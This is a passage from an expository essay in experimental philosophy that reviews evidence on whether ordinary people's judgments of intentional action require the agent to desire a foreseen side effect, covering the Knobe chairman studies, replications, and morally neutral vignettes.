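# Whether Desire Is Necessary for Folk Attributions of Intentional Action

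## The question and the vignette that raised it

Folk attributions of intentional action are judgments by people with no training in philosophy or law about whether somebody did something intentionally. Psychologists study these judgments to find out how people explain behaviour, and philosophers use them as evidence about the concept of intentional action. Much of the research since 2003 concerns one kind of case, in which someone foresees that an action will have a certain effect, does not want the effect, and acts anyway. Researchers ask whether people call such an effect intentional, and so whether their concept of intentional action requires a desire for the outcome or only the belief that it will follow.

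In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) gives an example that involves no harm to others. A runner sets out to run a marathon, believing that the race will wear down her sneakers, which are a family heirloom. Suppose she notices the damage during the race and is sorry about it, but keeps running. Bratman thought we would say that she wore down her sneakers intentionally, at least when they matter to her and she has the wear in mind as she runs. He also thought that she did not intend to wear them down. These two judgments sound contradictory, but whether they are depends on distinctions that people blur in everyday talk.

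### Goals, side effects and attitudes

The runner's goal, the thing she acts for, is running the race. A means is something she brings about in order to reach the goal, such as getting to the track by nine in the morning. The wear on her sneakers is a side effect, a result of the action that is neither her goal nor a means to it. A quick test for a side effect is whether the plan would have worked just as well without it, as the runner's would have if her sneakers had not worn down.

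Desire here means a positive attitude towards an outcome. The runner might desire the ruin of the sneakers, perhaps because she has always hated the heirloom. She might instead be indifferent, or she might be reluctant but accept their ruin in order to run the race. Neither indifference nor reluctant acceptance counts as desire. The definition is strict because "want" can be used so loosely that choosing to run counts as wanting to wear the sneakers down. In that sense, saying that she wanted to wear them down only repeats that she chose to run. Foresight is the agent's belief, before acting, that the action will or may bring about the outcome.

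The remaining distinction is between intending an outcome and bringing it about intentionally. An agent intends what she aims at, as a goal or as a means. Bratman describes the signs of an intention. A runner who intends to reach the track by nine will work out how to get there, guided by her beliefs about where it is. She does not look for ways to wear down her sneakers or adjust her stride to make sure the soles wear, so she does not intend the wear. Saying that she wore them down intentionally is a different claim, and people may say that an agent brought about an outcome intentionally even when she did not aim at it.

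Bratman distinguishes doing something intentionally from intending it because he thinks the two notions serve different purposes. In his view, calling actions intentional helps people pick out what an agent is responsible for, while the notion of intending helps explain how people plan. He quotes the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted to count every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable as part of the agent's intention, because nobody escapes responsibility for a bad consequence by pleading that they felt no desire for it. Bratman thinks this concern with responsibility shapes what people count as done intentionally, but he keeps it out of the notion of intending.

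According to the opposing position, which Bratman named the Simple View, a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do that very thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) challenges this view with a case adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern, and he keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he neither intended nor desired the harm. Most readers will probably find this case more convincing than the one about the sneakers. That should make them a little suspicious, because the two cases have the same structure and differ mainly in that people die in the second.

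### Two claims that can both be false

The desire requirement is the claim that people call an outcome intentional only if they think the agent desired it. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, describe it as the standard assumption. The foresight claim is that people will call an outcome intentional if the agent foresaw it and chose to act.

The desire requirement states a necessary condition and the foresight claim a sufficient one. They conflict in the case of the sorry runner, who foresees the wear on her sneakers but does not desire it. If the desire requirement is true, people should deny that she wore down the sneakers intentionally, and if the foresight claim is true, they should affirm it. The two claims therefore cannot both be true, but both could be false, so refuting the desire requirement would not establish the foresight claim.

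Suppose that people call a foreseen side effect intentional only when the agent has it in mind and has some stake in it. Then they will say that the runner wore down her heirloom sneakers intentionally, though she hated doing it, so desire is unnecessary. Foresight is not enough, because they will not say the same of a runner who knows that marathons wear down shoes but never thinks about her ordinary sneakers. Bratman left room for this possibility. His formula for when a foreseen result counts as done intentionally has a blank for whatever else is needed, and he asked whether to fill it with the condition that the agent is aware of bringing the result about and is not indifferent to it. Feltz's overview *The Knobe Effect* describes another way that desire could be unnecessary and foresight insufficient. Foresight might be enough when the side effect is bad, while a good side effect also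 requires an intention or a desire.

To test the desire requirement and the foresight claim, researchers need cases in which readers accept that the agent foresaw the outcome and did not desire it. If nearly everyone calls the outcome intentional in such a case, the desire requirement is false. If nearly everyone says it was not intentional, the foresight claim is false. If people call the outcome intentional in some of these cases but not in others, both claims are false as general statements, and researchers still have to find out what makes the difference.

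Readers have to accept that the agent lacked the desire, and they may not believe it just because the story says so. Split responses are also hard to interpret. If 55% of people say the agent acted intentionally, the desire requirement looks wrong as an account of everybody, but the other 45% may have a different concept or may have read the story differently.

### The chairman and the lieutenant

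In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, whose five-component model of the folk concept of intentional action included desire, reported that people consider an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. Knobe (2003) called that conclusion too hasty in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, a short paper with two experiments.

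In his first experiment, Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each one of two short stories at random. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the ...", says he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and starts the program. The program harms the environment. The help version is the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Knobe then asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment, and how much blame (or praise) he deserved on a scale from 0 to 6.

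Most people who read the harm version (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally.

Knobe worried that this might be a quirk of how people think about corporations and pollution, so he ran the second experiment with soldiers and 42 new people from the park. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill. In one version, the move will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and some will die. In the other, it will take them out of the line of fire and save them. In both, the lieutenant says he does not care at all what happens to the soldiers and only wants the hill. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

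People call bad foreseen side effects intentional more often than good ones, a pattern psychologists call the side-effect asymmetry or the Knobe effect. Taken at face value, it contradicts both claims. The harm version counts against the desire requirement, because the chairman professes no desire to harm the environment and most people still say he harmed it intentionally. The help version, which usually gets less attention, counts against the foresight claim. The chairman knows just as surely that the program will help the environment and makes the same choice, but most people deny that he helped intentionally.

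Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew this view after an early draft of Knobe's paper. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not the final authority, and that philosophers might still conclude that side effects are never truly intentional, whatever people say. But what people say is the main evidence for what the folk concept requires.

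### How well the result has held up

Knobe tested only 78 people in a park, but his finding has held up in much larger tests. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of their samples. Only 15 of the 28 findings, including Knobe's, were statistically significant in the original direction. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists the effect size as 1.75 standard deviations in the new data and 1.45 in the original.

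The best current figures come from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder 2026), which presented a slightly shortened chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people from Germany's general population, as part of the 2023 wave of a national household panel. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. That gap of 83 percentage points is wider than in nearly all earlier studies, which relied on whoever was easy to recruit.

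The asymmetry varies between groups. First-generation immigrants were about 10 points less likely than natives to call the harm intentional and about 11 points more likely to call the help intentional, while people in managerial jobs tended in the opposite direction. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory and say that their design cannot show how any individual reasons. The survey establishes that the asymmetry exists, at least in Germany, but does not help explain it.

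At least one study, *Assessing the Replicability of the Knobe Effect*, published in Persian, did not find the asymmetry with an Iranian sample and a range of scenarios. Both the participants and the scenarios differed from Knobe's, so it is hard to know which explains the result, but it is a reason not to call the effect universal.

### "Intention" and "intentionally"

Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, asked some people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and others whether it was his intention to harm it. Of the first group, 87% said yes, compared with only 29% of the second. For the help version, the figures were 20% and 0%. The experiment bears on whether people call the harm intentional simply because they think the chairman intended it. If they did, the chairman result would mostly reflect how readers see ruthless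 businessmen and show very little about side effects.

Perhaps people would feel the tension if they had to answer both questions side by side. The philosopher Hugh McCann tried this, and the gap grew: 80% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 12% that it was his intention to do so. Bratman's pair of answers about the runner, which looked like a contradiction, turns out to be the ordinary way of talking, at least about the chairman. (The 29% is not nothing, all the same. When the side effect was good, nobody at all said that it was the chairman's intention, so the badness of the outcome seems to affect this word a little as well.)

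Knobe and Burra also tested the story in Hindi, where the nearest word to "intentionally", *jaan-bujhkar*, derives from *jaan*, "to know", so Hindi should be at least as likely as any other language to support the foresight claim. They questioned 61 Hindi-speaking students. In the harm version, 75% said that the chairman acted *jaan-bujhkar*, compared with 14% in the help version. Yet 90% of those who answered a separate question about the help version agreed that he knew the program would help. The groups asked about knowledge had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the drop from 90% to 14% is too large to be explained by the small groups. When the outcome was good, most students did not consider knowledge of it enough to call the act *jaan-bujhkar*.

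### Why the chairman cannot settle the question

The harm version poses a problem because the chairman behaves badly. Readers blamed him a lot. Across Knobe's two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 out of 6, while praise averaged 1.4. Readers who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say "intentionally", with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise may underlie the asymmetry in "intentionally".

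Other researchers concluded that the concept of intentional action does require more than foresight, and that blame leads people to misapply it. Knobe and Burra describe two versions of this view. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that people avoid saying the chairman harmed the environment *unintentionally* because it would sound like excusing him. Malle and Sarah Nelson, and separately Thomas Nadelhoffer, argued that readers' negative emotions towards the chairman bias their answers. Knobe and Burra reply that such theories still have to explain why blame affects how people use "intentionally" but mostly not how they use "intention". This is a fair point, but it shows only that the two words differ. People might well use "intentionally" to condemn someone, yet apply it more strictly when there is nobody to condemn.

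The German data suggest that blame alone cannot explain why people call the harm intentional. Managers were more likely than other people to call it intentional, but they did not blame the chairman more. Respondents who said the harm was not intentional still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. But these are loose correlations and cannot show what the same people would have said if the chairman had done nothing wrong.

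The argument against the desire requirement also needs readers to believe the chairman when he says that he does not care. Guglielmo's review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) explains why they might not. People expect one another to prevent bad things and welcome good ones. Someone who expresses indifference to a coming harm therefore seems rather comfortable with it, while someone who uses the same words about a coming benefit seems, if anything, cold towards it. Indeed, people more often judged the harming chairman than the helping one to be in favour of the outcome. When Guglielmo and Malle rewrote the stories to make the harming chairman less welcoming of the outcome and the helping chairman more so, people judged the two effects equally intentional.

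This alone does not save the desire requirement, because readers can think the harming chairman is more in favour of the damage than the helping chairman is of the benefit without thinking he desires the damage. But it does mean that neither 82% nor 90.5% can be treated as the share of people who saw no desire and still said "intentionally". Nobody knows how many of the people who said "intentionally" believed the chairman was indifferent.

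The help version has the opposite weakness as a test of the foresight claim. "He intentionally helped the environment" sounds like a compliment, and readers may reject that description because the chairman has not earned praise.

Experimenters turned to neutral vignettes because a fairer test needs an outcome that is neither morally good nor morally bad, and an agent who would clearly prefer to avoid it. Bratman's runner comes close to meeting these conditions. If people say that she wore down her heirloom intentionally, neither blame nor a suspicion that she was secretly pleased is a good explanation. If they say that she did not, the foresight claim fails in a case where praise is not at issue.

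## The case that people require desire

The argument for the desire requirement has two premises. The first is that people say someone did something intentionally only if they think the person intended to do it. The second is that people think someone intended something only if they think the person desired it. It follows that people call an outcome intentional only if they think the agent desired it.

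The chairman looks like a counterexample, so defenders of the desire requirement add that readers do not believe he is indifferent and think he wanted the harm, at least a little. They rely heavily on this claim, because the research behind the rest of the argument is mostly about things people try to do, and very little of it covers side effects.

### How people define "intentionally"

Psychologists had proposed several accounts of what people mean by an intentional action, but disagreed about its components. In 1997 Malle and Knobe tried to settle the disagreement with data, as Malle and Nelson (2003) describe in *Judging Mens Rea*.

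They began by testing whether people share a concept of intentional action. Participants read 20 short descriptions of behaviour and rated how intentional each behaviour was, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (completely). About half of them first read a definition, which said that the person had a reason for what she did and chose to do it. The others relied on their own understanding of the word. The definition made no difference to how well people agreed. Any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, and each person's ratings correlated at about 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. Some of this was agreement about which behaviours were unclear. When people had to answer yes or no, 13 of the 20 behaviours were called intentional by more than 80% or fewer than 10% of them, and the other seven by between 27% and 63%.

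Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, ran two preregistered replications of the rating study, with 46 people and then with 817. They again found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered. They also found that people gave somewhat higher ratings from the point of view of the person acting than from that of an observer. Because they repeated only the rating study, their results are good evidence that people share a concept of intentionality but don't show whether desire is part of it.

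To find out what the concept contains, Malle and Knobe asked 159 undergraduates what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty of them offered only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Two coders sorted the other answers by what they mentioned:

| What the definition mentioned | Share of definitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 51% | "She made a decision to perform the action." |
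| Belief | 39% | "She thought about the act and its effect." |
| Desire | 27% | "He did it in hopes of getting some result." |
| Awareness | 23% | "He knows what he is doing." |

Students mentioned desire third most often, well behind belief. The 73% who did not mention it may still require it, because the question did not push anyone to give a complete definition, and no student mentioned all four items. But mentioning desire does not show that a student requires it. Someone defining a holiday may well mention the beach and still count a week in the mountains as a holiday.

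The coders also defined desire broadly, counting any answer that mentioned a desire for an outcome or described the outcome as a goal, purpose or aim. A student who wrote that people act intentionally when they act for a purpose would therefore count as naming desire. Bratman's runner acts for a purpose too, since she wants to run the marathon. But the desire requirement depends on whether she must also want to wear down her sneakers in order to wear them down intentionally, and none of the sample definitions covers that.

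### Darts and coins

None of the students seems to have mentioned skill, which some philosophers consider essential to intentional action. Malle and Knobe suspected that people rely on it anyway. In a pilot study, 141 undergraduates read about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try. His partner calls it a fluke, and the novice tries again and misses badly. Most students (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit the triple 20, but only 16% said his first hit was intentional. In another version, he hits it twice in a row, and 55% said his first hit was intentional.

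In the main experiment's story, David and his friends cannot agree on whether to go to a movie, so he flips a coin. It lands on tails, which means they go. Malle and Knobe varied whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he had heard that tails stood for going, and whether he had the skill to make a coin land the way he likes. They asked 132 undergraduates whether he *tried* to make the coin land on tails, whether he made it land on tails *intentionally*, or both.

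When David wanted to go and knew what tails meant, 81% of respondents said that he tried to get tails. The figure fell to 21% when he had only the desire and to 31% when he had only the belief. When he had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76% said that he got tails intentionally, compared with 3% when he lacked only the skill.

From these results Malle and Knobe built their five-component model. According to the model, people consider an action intentional if the agent

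- has a desire for an outcome,
- believes that the action will lead to that outcome,
- forms an intention to perform the action as a result,
- has the skill to perform it, and
- is aware of performing it.

The experiments support the model for the cases they tested, but they did not test side effects. The dart player is aiming at the triple 20. David either wants tails or has no reason to care for it, and he never gets tails as a by-product of doing something else. The closest test of the desire requirement is the drop from 81% to 31% when David no longer wants to go to the movie, but that result concerns "tried", and nobody would expect people to say that the runner *tried* to wear down her sneakers. Malle and Nelson's figures for "intentionally" compare a skilled David with an unskilled one, both of whom want tails. They show that desire is not sufficient, but they do not test whether it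 is necessary.

The model's wording leaves another gap. It requires a desire for *an* outcome, and the runner has one, because she wants to complete the marathon and believes that running will get her there. By that standard she runs intentionally. To conclude that she does not wear down her sneakers intentionally, one has to treat wearing them down as a separate action and note that she never formed an intention to do it. So the model excludes foreseen side effects only if people require an intention for each thing an agent does intentionally. Malle and Knobe built that requirement into the model, but neither the darts case nor the coin case tests it.

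Another of Malle's experiments shows why the gap matters. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997), Malle describes giving people two behaviours that could be intentional or not, one of which was "Anne drove above the speed limit". People rated the behaviour intentional when the description included a reason for it, and unintentional when the description included a mere cause. Reasons, in Malle's sense, are the beliefs and desires that led the agent to act. But few people speed for the sake of speeding. A driver who speeds because she is late wants to arrive on time, and she may have no positive attitude towards breaking the limit. If people call her speeding intentional because she had a reason for driving fast, they are relying on her desire to arrive on time rather than on any desire to speed.

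### From intention back to desire

The claim that people see an intention only where they see a desire has better support. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) treat both states as "pro attitudes", or attitudes of favouring something. They propose that people use three clues to distinguish desires from intentions. People can desire anything, including world peace or somebody else's victory, but they intend only their own actions. Desires are usually inputs to a person's reasoning, and intentions are its result. An intention also involves a commitment to act, whereas a person can have a desire for years without acting on it.

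Malle and Knobe checked the first two clues against how people use verbs. In a sample from newspapers and magazines, 98% of the things people were said to intend, plan or decide concerned themselves, compared with 63% of the things they were said to want, wish or hope for. When college students completed a stern sentence telling somebody else to be back by midnight, 94% chose a verb of desire, almost always "want". When the speaker would be the one back by midnight, 82% chose "intend" or "plan".

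In the test of an attitude's role in reasoning, students read about Beth, who is short of money and might buy high-risk stock. When she had concluded from her situation that she would buy it, 89% chose a verb of intention to describe her attitude towards the purchase, compared with only 30% when she was still worrying about losing money. Data from real texts show the same pattern but are limited, since only 15 of the 183 desire verbs in the sample came with any sign of their role in someone's reasoning.

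Malle and Knobe also explain how a desire becomes an intention. A woman who wants an outcome and believes that some action will produce it comes to want to do the action too. If she concludes that she can do it and that there is nothing else she wants more, she may form the intention. This helps with a case that might otherwise seem to be a counterexample to the desire requirement, in which a patient dreads the dentist but has a tooth pulled intentionally. He wants the extraction for the relief it will bring, and this can count as a positive attitude towards it. The runner has no such reason to want the wear on her sneakers.

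Malle and Nelson apply the distinction to the dentist, who knows that her patient will feel pain. They think most people would be uncomfortable saying that she intends the pain just because she expects it, and that one can say only that she anticipated it. For the same reason, they object to the legal term "oblique intention", for results that an agent foresees without wanting. They rely on what readers will find natural and offer no survey about the dentist, but the example fits the finding that few people call harming the environment the chairman's *intention*.

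Some of the evidence comes from a famous English criminal case. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through another woman's letter box and set it alight, and the fire killed the woman's two daughters. She said that she only meant to frighten the mother into leaving town. In an unpublished student thesis, 20 groups of undergraduates discussed a version of the case, and 16 of them concluded that she did not kill the children intentionally. What she did was terrible, so the result shows that blame does not automatically lead people to say "intentionally". But it cannot show that the students required a desire, because Mrs Hyam also said that it had never occurred to her that she might kill someone, and they could have based their conclusion on that lack of foresight.

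### Ordinary actions and a plastic bag

The remaining premise is that people call something intentional only if they think the agent intended it. This is the Simple View again, as a hypothesis about ordinary speakers. The chairman case is evidence against it, since Knobe and Burra found that far more people said he caused the harm "intentionally" than said it was his "intention" to cause it. But the chairman does something bad, and people might apply both words or neither when nothing bad happens.

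Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, tested this with eight everyday scenes. In each, someone does a simple thing and also brings about something else. Al turns on his computer, and it crashes when he checks his e-mail. Beth slams on the brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the seat. Ezra switches on his kitchen light and scares away a burglar he did not know was there. People rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that the agent intended each thing and that the agent did it intentionally.

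People gave similar ratings for "intended" and "intentionally". In the first study, 197 people rated Al's turning on his computer 6.45 for "intended" and 6.61 for "intentionally", and they rated the crash 1.40 and 1.45. In all eight scenes, the average ratings for the two words fell on the same side of the midpoint. Depending on the scene, 1% to 6% of responses treated something as intentional but not intended, or the reverse. In a second study with 231 people, Mele and colleagues asked instead whether the agent "had an intention" to do the thing "right then", and they found the same pattern.

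Mele and colleagues do not accept the Simple View and wanted to defend the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally must intend *something*. Still, their results are the best support for the Simple View as a description of ordinary talk. The design may have contributed a little to these results, since everyone judged all eight scenes and saw both words each time, and a referee pointed out that people might start answering by pattern. This probably matters little, because McCann's side-by-side questions about the chairman widened the gap between the two words.

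However, seven of the eight scenes cannot separate desire from foresight. Ezra did not want to scare the burglar, but he did not know about the burglar either, and none of the other six scenes mentions that the agent foresaw the unwanted effect. In the eighth, Greg drives to work and runs over a small, empty plastic bag "that he notices but doesn't care about". Greg's ratings should be about as low as Ezra's, which were around 1.5, if people require desire, but high if foresight is enough.

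In the first study, Greg's running over the bag received average ratings of 4.20 for "intended" and 4.38 for "intentionally". In the second, the averages were 4.18 and 4.33. All four are just above the neutral point of 4, but the standard deviation was about two points, so people disagreed rather than all choosing the neutral answer. Greg is a single case, and noticing a bag while driving is not quite the same as expecting beforehand to hit it. Still, a good many people were willing to say that he *intended* to run over something he did not care about. In this case the two words received similar ratings, as the argument requires, but the step from intention to desire starts to look weak.

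### Whether readers think the chairman wanted the harm

None of this resolves the chairman case, so the remaining defence is that readers think he wanted the harm. Guglielmo's review gives one reason why they might, and Uttich and Lombrozo's *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (2010) gives another. Uttich and Lombrozo argue from three experiments that people use norms to infer what someone is thinking. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, so stopping reveals almost nothing about what a driver wants, but a driver who goes through it must have had a motive strong enough to overcome the usual ones. In the same way, the chairman who breaks a norm by harming the environment reveals more about himself than the one who helps it.

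If the defence is right, changing how much the agent seems to want the outcome should change how intentional people judge it to be. Guglielmo and Malle tested this in the first four studies of *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* and found that judgments of intentionality followed the agent's desire, for both moral and nonmoral actions. Cova reports in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, a review of this research, that people find the harm less intentional when the chairman regrets it, and the help more intentional when he is glad about it.

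Cova also describes a story by Mele and Fiery Cushman in which regret strongly affects people's judgments. A woman named Ann has to fill in an empty pond to prevent a mosquito infestation, and she deeply regrets that this will make the children who play there sad. Most people said that she did not make the children sad intentionally, although she foresaw and caused their sadness. When Cova tested a similar story with an agent who was indifferent to the children, people considered causing the sadness much more intentional.

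These results show that the agent's attitude matters a great deal, but not that people require a desire. By the strict definition, the regretful Ann and the indifferent agent both lack a desire, so the desire requirement predicts a "no" in each case if readers took both stories at face value. A defender can reply that readers do not believe the agent is indifferent. But the view that people merely require the agent not to be *reluctant* predicts the same results without supposing that readers see a hidden wish to upset the children.

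Cova's own objection to Guglielmo and Malle is that attitude does not explain the whole difference in how intentional people judge harm and help to be. He finds that, in their results, people judged harm more intentional than help even when the agent's attitude was the same. He takes this to favour Knobe's later view, on which people expect an agent to be against harm and in favour of help, and so need less enthusiasm from the agent before they call a harm intentional.

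This is compatible with Guglielmo's report that people judged the two effects equally intentional once the two chairmen's attitudes were rewritten. If the helper has to be more enthusiastic than the harmer for that to happen, then people are applying a lower threshold to harm, as Cova argues.

Later work also supports Cova. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) tested competing explanations of the side-effect asymmetry in a series of studies, and found that shifts in the attitude people expect by default best explained judgments of intentionality. When they changed that default attitude in a final experiment, the judgments changed as predicted.

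A defender of the desire requirement can accept all of this, because the requirement is only that desire be *necessary*. If people see the same amount of desire in two agents and still judge the harm more intentional, something besides desire affects their answers. But they might still call neither outcome intentional if they saw no desire at all. Cova's objection refutes the claim that desire explains the whole asymmetry, but refuting the desire requirement would take evidence that people call an outcome intentional even when they see no desire.

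### Asking about desire directly

The obvious way to look for such people is to ask them about both desire and intentional action. Sripada (2011, *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*) did this with 450 people recruited online, divided into six groups of 75. Each group read one story about the chairman of Acme Software, whose new program will raise profits but also affect a neighbouring organisation called Beta. In the harm versions, Beta has to shut down permanently. Otherwise the stories follow Knobe's, including the chairman's reply and the matching help versions.

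The stories also varied in what Beta was. For some people it was a charity that cleans up polluted parks and streams, for others a chemical company that pollutes them, and for others a clinic that performs late-term abortions. Sripada chose these so that readers would disagree about whether harming Beta was a bad thing. He then asked, among other questions, how far people agreed that the chairman harmed (or helped) Beta intentionally, and how far they agreed that he desired that Beta be harmed (or helped). The answers ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and these were the averages:

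| Beta | Harm: intentional | Harm: desired | Help: intentional | Help: desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1.11 | −0.12 | −1.91 | −2.17 |
| Chemical company | 0.60 | −0.37 | −1.37 | −1.80 |
| Abortion clinic | 0.53 | 0.03 | −1.60 | −1.59 |

In all three harm stories, people on average agreed that the chairman harmed Beta intentionally but did not agree that he desired the harm. The average intentionality ratings were between 0.53 and 1.11 on a scale that goes up to 3, so Sripada exaggerates in saying that people "strongly agreed". But with 75 people in each group, even the lowest average is more than two standard errors above the midpoint.

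The text of the paper gives the average desire rating for the chemical company as 0.37, which would mean that people leaned towards seeing a desire. The table has −0.37, which must be right, because Sripada says in the sentence that gives 0.37 that people disagreed. He also calls the disagreement significant, although the p-value is 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The safe conclusion is that desire ratings in all three harm stories were close to the midpoint, and none was clearly on either side.

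The defence of the desire requirement gets half of what it needs from these figures. Readers do see more desire in the harming chairman than in the helping one, by between 1.4 and 2.1 points, even though both use the same words. They are fairly sure that the helper does not desire the help and unsure about the harmer. The difference also matters to their answers. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some third factor, the route through desire explained between 38.5% and 51.7% of the variance in intentionality ratings, depending on the story. A direct effect of harm versus help remained in every story. (An analysis like this cannot establish which judgment came first. Someone who has decided that the harm was intentional may raise their estimate of the chairman's desire to match.)

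According to the defence, readers think the chairman *wanted* the harm, but on average they do not say that he did. Sripada concludes that the results are inconsistent with a model that requires desire and proposes that people look to the agent's deeper values instead.

That conclusion is a little too quick, because an average near the midpoint can come from two groups of people with opposite views. Suppose that 45 of the 75 people who read about the charity rated desire at 1 and intentionality at 3, while the other 30 rated both at −2. The averages would be −0.2 for desire and 1.0 for intentionality, close to what Sripada found, but none of these people would have called the harm intentional without seeing a desire for it. The real answers had standard deviations of nearly two points, which is wide enough to make some split of this kind possible.

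Sripada's averages don't show how many of the people who denied that the chairman desired the harm still said that he caused it intentionally. They do make the desire requirement harder to believe. For it to hold, nearly everyone who judged the harm intentional must also have seen at least a slight desire for it, and the people who saw none must have been numerous or emphatic enough to bring the average desire rating down to zero.

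The chemical company case also shows how hard it is to remove blame from these stories. Readers rated harming the company as slightly good on balance (−0.55 on a scale where 3 is very bad), yet they still leaned towards saying that the chairman harmed it intentionally. The badness of the outcome is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But readers also found the chairman somewhat blameworthy (0.96 on a scale that goes up to 3), as he had put his neighbours out of business for money and said that he did not care.

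## Morally neutral side effects

Even in Sripada's chemical company case, readers could blame the chairman for something. Other experimenters chose outcomes that hardly anyone would blame or praise a person for, such as a change in regional sales, the colour of a product or the loss of a tree. If people call such an outcome intentional while thinking that the agent did not want it, the desire requirement is false, and their answer cannot be attributed to blame.

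### Three senses of "neutral"

An outcome can be neutral in three ways, and one that is neutral in one way need not be neutral in the others. It may be morally neutral, meaning that it has no moral value. It may leave the agent no better or worse off. Or it may break no norm, where a norm is any rule, convention or standard that applies to what the agent is doing. Bratman's runner does nothing wrong and breaks no norm by wearing down her sneakers, but she loses an heirloom. If she wore them to a black-tie dinner, she would break a norm, though she might be no worse off.

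The best-known experiments all try to remove moral value, but most of them leave in a cost, a gain or a broken norm:

| Side effect | Moral value | Cost or gain to the agent | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's sales fall in New Jersey | None | Cost | No |
| Its sales rise in New Jersey | None | Gain | No |
| A customer pays a dollar more for a drink | None | Cost | No |
| He gets the drink in a souvenir cup | None | Small gain | No |
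| A product comes out in a colour its industry avoids | None | None mentioned | Yes |
| It comes out in a colour its industry uses | None | None mentioned | No |
| A company cuts down a tree its chairman hates | None | Gain | No |
| It cuts down a tree he is attached to | None | Cost | No |

Only the product in its usual colour is neutral in all three ways, and the experimenters included it only as a comparison for the unusual colour. When people call one of the other outcomes intentional, a cost or a broken norm may be the reason. This is a bigger problem for the foresight claim than for the case against the desire requirement. If people see no desire for an outcome and still call it intentional, their judgment is a counterexample to the desire requirement, whatever their reason. Their judgment supports the foresight claim only if nothing but foresight and choice could have led them to it.

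### Sales in New Jersey

Joshua Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow wrote an early story of this kind. Susan, the president of a computer corporation, learns from her assistant that a new program will increase sales in Massachusetts but decrease them in New Jersey. She works out that the losses in New Jersey should be a little smaller than the gains in Massachusetts, and she approves the program. Edouard Machery (2008) reports in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that 75% of people said she brought about the decrease intentionally.

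Susan does what a competent manager would do, and she has no reason to want lower sales anywhere. Three quarters of people therefore appear to have called an undesired side effect intentional, but two features of the story make it an imperfect test. When Susan announces her decision, she says that they will be increasing sales in one state and decreasing them in the other, which makes the decrease sound like part of what she has decided to do. Readers also aren't told how the program works, and those who imagine Susan moving salespeople from New Jersey to Massachusetts may see the decrease as part of how she achieves the increase.

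Cova describes a matched pair of stories by Jennifer Wright and John Bengson. In one, a vice-president tells the chairperson of a company that a new program will increase profits but also decrease sales in New Jersey. The chairperson answers, as Knobe's chairman did, that they don't care at all about decreasing sales and only want to make as much profit as possible. In the other story, the program increases the New Jersey sales. Most people said that the chairperson intentionally decreased sales in the first story, and most said that the chairperson did not intentionally increase them in the second. So the side-effect asymmetry appears even when the bad side effect is only a drop in one region's sales.

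People did not blame the chairperson for the decrease more than they praised the chairperson for the increase. Knobe's chairman had received far more blame for the harm than praise for the help, which made it tempting to explain one asymmetry by the other. That explanation is not available for the sales stories. (People may still have given some blame for the decrease. The comparison shows only that they gave no more of it than they gave praise for the increase.)

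The sales stories also weaken the defence that readers see a hidden desire. Readers could suspect that a ruthless businessman enjoys ruining things, or at least does not mind, but they would find it much harder to suspect that somebody who cares only about profit secretly wants to sell less. This is a guess about what readers would think, but a defender of the desire requirement has to explain why they would believe in such a desire.

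Wright and Bengson's own explanation is that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that an agent who is responsible for something did it intentionally. Responsibility is broader than blame, so the rule can also apply to neutral side effects such as changes in sales figures. Cova objects that people with Asperger syndrome (now diagnosed as part of autism) praise the helping chairman highly, and so presumably hold him responsible, yet still show the usual asymmetry. Cova adds that among other people, too, judgments of responsibility do not always match judgments of intentional action.

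### The free cup and the extra dollar

Machery wrote two stories meant to leave no room for praise or blame. In both, a dehydrated man named Joe goes to a smoothie shop for the largest drink it sells. In the free-cup story, the cashier tells him the Mega-Sized Smoothie comes in a special commemorative cup. Joe says he doesn't care about the cup and just wants the biggest smoothie they have. In the extra-dollar story, the cashier tells him the drink now costs a dollar more, and Joe says he doesn't care if he has to pay a dollar more. He buys the drink in both stories.

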